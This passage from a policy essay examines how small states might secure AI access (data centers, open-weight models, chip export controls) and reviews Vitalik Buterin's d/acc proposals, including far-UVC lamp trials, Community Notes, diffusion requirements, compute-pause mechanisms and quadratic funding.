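Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country except the United States and China has a credible path to building frontier models independently. They recommend that other states stop trying to match the leaders and buy the parts of AI they can control. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

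| What the state controls | What it has to do | Cost | What it still needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running models** | Operate data centers at home for government, power grids and hospitals | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Processors, and a model to run |
| **Data and law** | Keep authority over sensitive data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest | Access to the developer's records |
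| **National models** | Adapt open-weight models to local languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | New open-weight models to adapt |
| **Testing and staff** | Test models independently and train people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Enough good jobs to keep trained people at home |

Even the small state could afford most of this. The developer of Kimi K3, the open-weight Chinese model that trails the American ones in cyber attack, recommends running it on at least 64 processors. At the cluster price of $30,000 to $50,000 per processor, one installation costs $2 million to $3 million. The small state could buy 60 to 100 installations for $200 million, or 0.4 percent of its annual income, before paying for electricity and staff.

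Owning the data center does not end the dependence. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in the Center for a New American Security's index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Processors are a particular problem because the US government controls their export. On November 15, 2026, it announced a rule against using data centers in other countries to get around those controls, for reasons given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues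 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying companies with American headquarters. A Brazilian hospital group that wants to run its own model may therefore need Washington's permission to import the chips, while an American company in Brazil may be exempt.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They also want written guarantees of access, like those allies negotiate for energy and weapons. Such guarantees may not be fully believable. European countries built their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could have denied them GPS in a crisis, even though most of them were its allies.

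A few smaller countries have leverage. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, so even the United States and China depend on them. Most small states have nothing comparable. Woodward and Rogoyski think that for these states, spending on basic security almost certainly buys more protection today than spending on training models.

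### Open weights, cheap drones and shared computers

The case that AI helps the weaker side begins with open-weight models. CEPA, a think tank, argues that they attract buyers because no country can suddenly ban their use. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Encryption is an encouraging precedent. The United States restricted its export in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000 because the knowledge spread anyway.

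The comparison with encryption is limited, because an encryption program runs on any phone, whereas Kimi K3 needs 64 expensive processors. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but export controls can still work at certain chokepoints. Most users of very large models rent computers from a cloud company, and a government can give that company orders.

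Access to open weights also depends on someone continuing to publish them. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and China could stop releasing new ones. In July 2026, after reports that the United States might restrict the use of Chinese open models, a group representing 179 founders and companies urged it not to. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a website that might close. A stored model stays available but becomes outdated, and attackers can use the same model after removing its safeguards.

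Autonomous weapons might help a small country that runs out of people before it runs out of money. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight had raised Ukraine's hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones then took one or two. At $500 a drone, that cuts the cost of a hit from $4,000 or more to $1,000 or less. The software also means that jamming the pilot's signal no longer protects the target.

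But richer attackers can buy the same software. When machines replace soldiers, relative income matters more and relative population matters less, which helps some weak states and hurts others. China has about 60 times as many people as Taiwan but an economy only a little over 20 times as large, so this shift helps Taiwan. It hurts Ukraine, because Russia has about 3.5 times Ukraine's population but an economy more than 11 times as large.

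States can also share the cost of computers. A $40 billion data center would take 80 percent of the small state's annual income, but only 8 percent of the combined income of ten states of the same size. The European Union plans seven large computing centers, called gigafactories, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). If each has about 100,000 processors, as in the plan Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the seven will have about 700,000 in total. One American company, SpaceXAI, already has 550,000 at a single site and plans to reach a million.

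The European centers would not match the frontier, but they could run many copies of an open model. The partners would still have to import the processors and trust whichever country hosts the building, since its government could cut them off in a crisis.

### When the richer side gains

AI favors the richer side most in contests that the better model keeps winning, such as those between an intruder trying to stay hidden and a detection system. It favors the weaker side more in tasks that any good enough model can finish, such as proving that a program has no flaw of a certain kind. As AI gets cheaper, poor countries will be able to afford more of these proofs.

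A short lead in AI is dangerous if the leader can exploit it using weapons it already has, or if AI research speeds up so much that followers stop catching up. If the leader must first build factories or train an army, its methods have more time to spread to others. States could also gain time through sabotage, but mostly those that can see what a rival is doing and survive its retaliation.

Machines that replace soldiers and officials will strengthen whoever controls them. Inside a country, citizens keep some protection if several independent bodies must agree before the machines act. Between countries, the weaker side needs barriers or defenses that work as well against machines as they did against soldiers, because it can no longer count on the attacker's public to tire of casualties.

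A weaker party can rely on AI for its defense if it has the weights, processors and staff to keep a model running when a supplier leaves, and if that model can handle the attackers the party faces. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend testing this regularly. A government can switch its hospitals and power companies to the stored model for a day and see what stops working.

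## Proposals for defensive technology that spreads power

Woodward and Rogoyski's advice helps a small state choose among existing technologies, while Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants engineers and funders to change which technologies become available. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favor defense and spread power. He was responding both to people who want to speed up all technology and to people who would put advanced AI under a single international body.

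### Two tests and the argument behind them

Defensive technology that spreads power should help people protect themselves more than it helps anyone attack them, and it should do so without giving more power to a central authority. Encryption meets both conditions, while a medieval castle meets the first but not the second, because it protected only its lord. In *d/acc* (January 2025), Buterin says he wants defense like that of democratic Switzerland rather than that of feudal lords in their castles.

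Together, the two essays make roughly this argument:

1. People can choose which technologies to develop first, and their choices affect how easy it is to attack and defend.
2. When attack is easy, people suffer repeated harm until someone powerful offers to protect them, and they may never be able to remove that protector.
3. A central authority strong enough to protect everyone is itself a danger, because it can make mistakes or abuse its power.
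4. When people can protect themselves cheaply, they have less need of such a protector, so free and democratic institutions are more likely to last.
5. Holding back technology in general gives up large benefits, and it cannot work forever because whoever cheats gets ahead.
6. People should therefore speed up defensive technologies that small groups can use for themselves.

Buterin's argument relies heavily on the claim that free institutions last longer where defense is easy, and his evidence for it is mostly geographical. He thinks mountains helped Switzerland survive while leaving much power to its cantons and settling major questions by referendum. His other example is Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where people lived for centuries largely outside the control of lowland kingdoms. He contrasts both with the Eurasian steppes, which had no such barriers.

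Other countries fit the claim less well. Afghanistan and North Korea are also mountainous, but neither has a free government, while Denmark is small, flat and democratic. Easy defense probably helps a free society survive but does little to create one. The protection can also end. James C. Scott, whose book *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) is Buterin's source on Zomia, wrote that his account stops applying after about 1950, because roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the hills. In terms of the safety condition, the hills had a high B until these technologies made them cheaper for richer states to reach.

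### Four kinds of defense

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into biological, physical, cyber and information defense. He distinguishes cyber defense from information defense by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They usually would if someone stole a password, but often wouldn't if someone wrote a misleading post.

| Domain and example | What it protects against | Who can afford it | Whether it works against a rich state |
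|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological:** far-ultraviolet lamps | Germs in indoor air | Most employers in rich countries, few households in poor ones | Partly. A state can choose a germ that spreads another way. |
| **Physical:** solar panels with batteries | Power cuts from storms or attacks on the grid | Many households in richer countries, and clinics elsewhere with aid | Partly. Thousands of small systems are harder to bomb than one power station, but heavy industry still needs the grid. |
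| **Cyber:** hardware security keys | Tricks that steal passwords | Almost any organization, at about $30 a key | Only against that trick. A state can use spyware instead. |
| **Information:** Community Notes | Misleading posts on social media | Free for users, but a platform has to run it | Weakly. A state can pay people to pose as independent raters. |

Solar panels keep working if their owner falls out with the supplier, but not every physical defense Buterin praises does. He points to Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by the American company SpaceX, as crucial to keeping Ukraine connected. Starlink helped Ukraine defend itself against a stronger country, but it also gave Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, a say in how Ukraine fought. In September 2022, he refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack.

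A security key is a small device that a user plugs in when logging in. It checks the website's address, so a fake login page gets nothing useful. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017. Those employees must have been targets for governments as well as criminals, so the result is encouraging for anyone who can afford a $30 key.

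Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add corrections to posts. A simple vote would reward whichever political camp had more members online, so the system looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. It models each rating as:

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the average rating, i(rater) is how generous the rater usually is, and the two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If only raters at one end of that scale like a note, the product of the f terms accounts for its good ratings and i(note) stays low. X normally publishes a note only when i(note) reaches about 0.4.

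Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that posts on X got about 46 percent fewer reposts after a Community Note appeared, but only about 12 percent fewer overall, because most of the sharing happened before the note. A government with thousands of paid raters could also have some of them imitate each camp for months and then all endorse a false note. X's owner can also change the system at any time. Buterin would prefer to build something like Community Notes into browsers, where it would cover the whole internet.

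### Cleaning the air

Germicidal ultraviolet light destroys germs in the air, but the conventional kind can burn skin and eyes, so installers have to enclose it or aim it above people's heads. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometers, and barely penetrates living cells. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, a review of methods for cleaning air, explains that far-UVC lamps can therefore shine throughout an occupied room without acute harm to people. The lamps could also be effective against a new virus from the day it appeared, long before a vaccine was available.

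*Exploring far-UVC* describes a 2022 laboratory test in which far-UVC lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4 percent. To match that, ventilation would have had to replace all the air in the room 184 times an hour, compared with about 20 times in hospital operating rooms.

Results from buildings where people live have been much less clear. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues tested conventional ultraviolet devices in four Australian care homes (*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, 2025). They ran the devices in one part of each home and left them off in another, then swapped. Residents had 227 respiratory infections with the devices on and 248 with them off. The estimated reduction was 9 percent, but the data were compatible with anything from a 23 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. A separate analysis of weekly trends,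 which the researchers added after the trial ran longer than planned, found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2 percent. The devices were only in shared spaces, so they could not prevent infections caught in bedrooms.

A Danish trial of far-UVC had a more dramatic result, but it is harder to believe. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared two care homes that had lamps with ten that did not. In the home with lamps only in its common rooms, the rate of infections needing hospital treatment was 88 percent lower than in the ten. In the home that also had lamps in residents' bedrooms, it was 31 percent lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More light should not protect people less, so something else probably explains much of the 88 percent. The more successful home had younger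 residents and daily cleaning of its common rooms, and the researchers adjusted for age but not for cleaning. They also did not assign the homes at random, and the lamp's manufacturer is among their affiliations. They call the findings preliminary. They also expanded their checks for ozone, a harmful gas that the lamps can produce.

A stricter French trial may be more conclusive. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes the plan to keep 848 devices in 12 nursing homes until April 2026. Every device looks switched on, but hidden filters block the ultraviolet light in half of the homes at a time, so neither residents nor staff can tell which homes are getting the treatment.

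The price of far-UVC lamps has fallen enough that many organizations can afford them. Jeff Kaufman (2026), in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, disputes Damon Binder's estimate that air filters are cheaper. Binder had priced a $2,500 lamp, and Kaufman found one for $500. The table gives the five-year cost of cleaning a room's air by the equivalent of one extra air change an hour. The filter's cost is for running it at half speed, because at full speed it is so loud that people unplug it.

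| Room | $500 far-UVC lamp | Cheapest filter at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 square meters, 2.5 meters high | $53 | $106 |
| 240 square meters, 2.5 meters high | about $270 | $848 |
| 240 square meters, 6 meters high | about $370 | $2,035 |

The lamp figures for the two larger rooms are somewhat higher than Kaufman's because they allow for the lamp fading with age, as his figure for the small room does. The lamp does better in large rooms because its light travels further before it reaches a wall. Binder accepted that the lamp was cheaper but thought Kaufman might overstate how much less a filter cleans at lower speeds. With the filter at full speed in the small room, the two cost the same.

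Neither is cheap for the poor. In a comment on Kaufman's post, a reader in Nigeria put the price of the $500 lamp at about 650,000 naira, more than nine months' pay at the minimum wage. Kaufman suggested a filter for about 120,000 naira, which would also remove dust and smoke but still costs nearly two months' pay. A government could afford the lamps more easily. For the small state with the $50 billion economy, putting two lamps in each of 100,000 classrooms, clinics and other shared rooms would cost $100 million, or 0.2 percent of a year's national income.

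Whether the lamps could stop an epidemic depends on the disease. Suppose a classroom gets two air changes an hour from ventilation and a lamp adds the equivalent of 9.8, Kaufman's average for the small room. If the air mixes well, the concentration of germs falls to 2/11.8, or 17 percent of its earlier level. Let R be the number of people each patient infects, f the share of infections that people catch from the air in rooms with lamps, and e the share of those that the lamps prevent:

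new R = R × (1 − f × e)

If f is 50 percent and e is 80 percent, R falls by 40 percent. An R of 1.5 drops to 0.9 and the disease dies out, while an R of 3 drops to 1.8 and the disease keeps spreading. The assumed values are optimistic, given the Australian results. Buterin combines air cleaning with other measures. In his 2042 scenario, buildings filter their air, pocket testers beep when they detect a new virus, and enough people then put on masks or stay at home to push R below 1. If the lamps had reduced R to 1.8, those other measures would have to prevent about 45 percent of the remaining infections.

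To evade the lamps, a rich state could choose a more contagious germ, or one that spreads through food or touch. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people and developed strains that resisted antibiotics. Ultraviolet light would probably still have killed those strains, so the lamps would have made some of that work less useful. But the lamps protect more dependably against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, where nobody has chosen the germ to get past them.

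### Making technology spread

*Balance of power*, Buterin's December 2025 essay, takes up a problem that better defenses do not solve, which is that the leading organizations may keep pulling further ahead. Large organizations have always had economies of scale, meaning that each unit costs them less as they grow. This advantage used to be limited because big organizations were slow and hard to coordinate, and because their knowledge leaked out as employees changed jobs and rivals copied their products. Buterin thinks automation is making large organizations faster and easier to coordinate, while proprietary technology is slowing the spread of their knowledge, since customers can use an online service for years without learning how it works.

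His remedy is to require more diffusion, the spread of technology and know-how beyond the organization that developed them. His examples include the European Union's rule that phones must use a standard USB-C charging port, bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and "copyleft" software licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to share its code. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are.

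This is largely a concession that defense alone is not enough. Defensive technology raises B, while diffusion slows the growth of P, which would otherwise eventually overtake any fixed B. Buterin treats the two policies as complements. Diffusion keeps anyone from getting too far ahead, and good defenses make it safer for many people to have powerful technology.

But somebody has to impose the requirement. The European Union could require a common charger because it has about 450 million consumers, and Apple changed the iPhone's port in 2023. A small state cannot force a foreign AI company to share its methods, because the company can stop selling there. It may still benefit from rules that larger markets make, as small states did when Apple changed the port worldwide. But large powers have the least reason to share the technologies that weak states most need protection from, and they are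 unlikely to accept a common standard for missile guidance, for example.

Access may also achieve less than Buterin hopes. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, argues that technology gives control to those who make the tools, even when the tools are open source. Anyone may rewrite an open-source browser, but hardly anyone has the skill or time, so nearly everyone uses what the makers provide. AI could narrow that gap by doing the rewriting, but Nielsen expects only a partial improvement because people would still have to know what to ask for. Use of AI is also uneven. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that more than half the population uses it in some countries, but probably less than a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

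### Whether there is enough time

Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence follows three years later, there is no time to secure the world's software and refit its buildings, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous technologies.

He replies in *d/acc* by adding two ways of doing so. One is legal liability for the users of AI, the companies that offer it as a service and its developers. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. Liability for owners could be hard on organizations that already struggle to install updates. A hospital whose old servers were hijacked by an AI might face a ruinous lawsuit on top of the attack, while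 a large technology company could afford both security and lawyers.

If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received a signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so no government could shut down its rivals' data centers and keep its own running, which should appeal to small states. The plan is meant to gain time for spreading power, but it would also concentrate a good deal of power, because each of the three bodies would have a veto over nearly all the world's AI hardware.

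Buterin calls both measures temporary, because what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. Even two years is not long for this kind of work, since the Australian care-home trial took 26 months and did not settle whether ultraviolet devices prevent infections.

### Defensive research that helps attackers

A scientist who studies how a virus might escape a vaccine also learns how to make a virus that escapes it. Even a finished vaccine can help an aggressor, which could immunize its own troops before releasing the germ. Nielsen expects that sorting technologies into offensive and defensive ones will be very hard, and notes that many governments with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. Between the world wars, Madariaga made much the same complaint about weapons.

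Buterin accepts that the sorting will be imperfect and says that unclear cases do not discredit the clear ones. This is a reasonable answer if funders concentrate on the clear cases. Better germicidal lamps and air filters are clear cases, because nobody has to create a dangerous virus to build them and they work on germs that no one has studied. Research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them is at the other extreme. Buterin thinks government-funded research of this kind may have caused the Covid pandemic.

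AI models are among the hard cases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A similar model might help a poor country's laboratory design a vaccine. If a developer publishes the weights, as a policy of diffusion would favor, no foreign government can switch off the laboratory's copy, but novices can also easily remove the safeguards.

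### When many people could cause a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of this danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or gray, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. He hypothesizes, without claiming to know, that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world gets far better at policing individuals and governing states. To show what prevention might require, he describes a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that streams video and sound for monitoring.

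Suppose a million people can release a catastrophic germ, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one release is then 63 percent a year. If defenses stop 99 percent of releases, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 1 percent a year, but it is still 39 percent over 50 years. Defenses that stop 99.9 percent would reduce the 50-year chance to about 5 percent. Spreading power therefore requires much better defenses when that power includes the ability to kill millions.

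The risks of central control add up in the same way. A world government with a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a tyranny that nobody could remove would also have a 39 percent chance of doing so over 50 years. Buterin stresses this danger. In his online polls, people preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly over it, whichever monopolist he proposed. Nielsen points out that Buterin founded a decentralized currency, so his followers could be expected to answer this way.

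Nielsen thinks d/acc is very sensible if there are no "recipes for ruin", technologies that are easy to make and could wreck civilization. If there are, he thinks d/acc is a good start but leaves out the main task, which is to avoid discovering them. There are other options besides d/acc and freedom tags. Buterin notes that a person can design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the material within five days. Governments could require the companies that make DNA to check every order against a list of dangerous sequences. This is central control, but it would mean monitoring a few hundred suppliers instead of everyone, and it would greatly reduce the million in the example.

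### Local tyrants

A defense that keeps a distant government out also protects whoever is in charge locally. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin acknowledges that the absence of a faraway power can leave room for "local hegemons to steal and oppress". In Switzerland, his preferred example, the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden refused to let women vote on cantonal matters until the federal supreme court ordered it to in 1990. More local autonomy would have made those women wait longer.

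His second test partly answers this objection if it applies at every level. Encryption protects a villager from the village chief as well as from the national government, whereas a wall around the village protects the chief from outsiders without protecting villagers from the chief. But many defenses need a group to run them, and the group needs a leader. If a community has its own power supply, clinic and drones, outsiders may find it very hard to coerce, and a dissenting member may find it very hard to get help. That member probably needs two protections that are not technologies: a right to leave and an outside court.

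### Who pays

Markets tend to supply too little protection because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. If a $500 lamp in a shop prevents $2,000 worth of illness but saves the owner only $300, the owner will not buy it. Nielsen considers this the main question d/acc leaves open, and notes that the makers of Covid vaccines received almost none of the value they created. The problem is worse for the poor, who cannot pay much even for the benefit they themselves receive.

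One mechanism Buterin favors is quadratic funding, which gives more weight to the number of donors than to their wealth. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

total = (√c1 + √c2 + … + √cn)²

Under quadratic funding, if 100 people give $1 each, the total is $10,000, so a central fund adds $9,900 to their $100. If one person gives $100, the fund adds nothing. Real funds have less money, so they scale these additions down. A rich donor who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts also gets the $9,900, so the system needs a reliable way to tell people apart. Buterin reports that it also turns into a popularity contest, in which software that everyone depends on but nobody sees gets little. The poor cannot supply the fund's money, so it has to come from someone else.

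Governments can offer larger sums. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries at a capped price. This protected people in countries that could not have paid the market price, though the donors chose which disease to target.

Funding under the d/acc name is much smaller. Buterin's essays describe Balvi, an organization he funded from a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021. It has backed far-UVC research, air-quality monitoring in India and Sri Lanka, cheap tests and two vaccine projects, on the condition that the work be open source. 80,000 Hours interviewed Buterin about his ideas and publicized a program at the investor Entrepreneur First for founders of defensive technology companies. In January 2026 Buterin set aside 16,384 ether, mainly for secure open-source software and hardware. It was then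 worth about $45 million, about a thousandth of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center.

Few of the resulting products are in wide use. The Australian, Danish and French care-home trials used fewer than 1,200 ultraviolet devices in total, while the small state's plan would need 200,000 lamps. Buterin wrote in January 2025 that the leading projects in most of his fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary. Community Notes has reached far more people than the lamps have, because the company that owned the platform turned it on for everyone.
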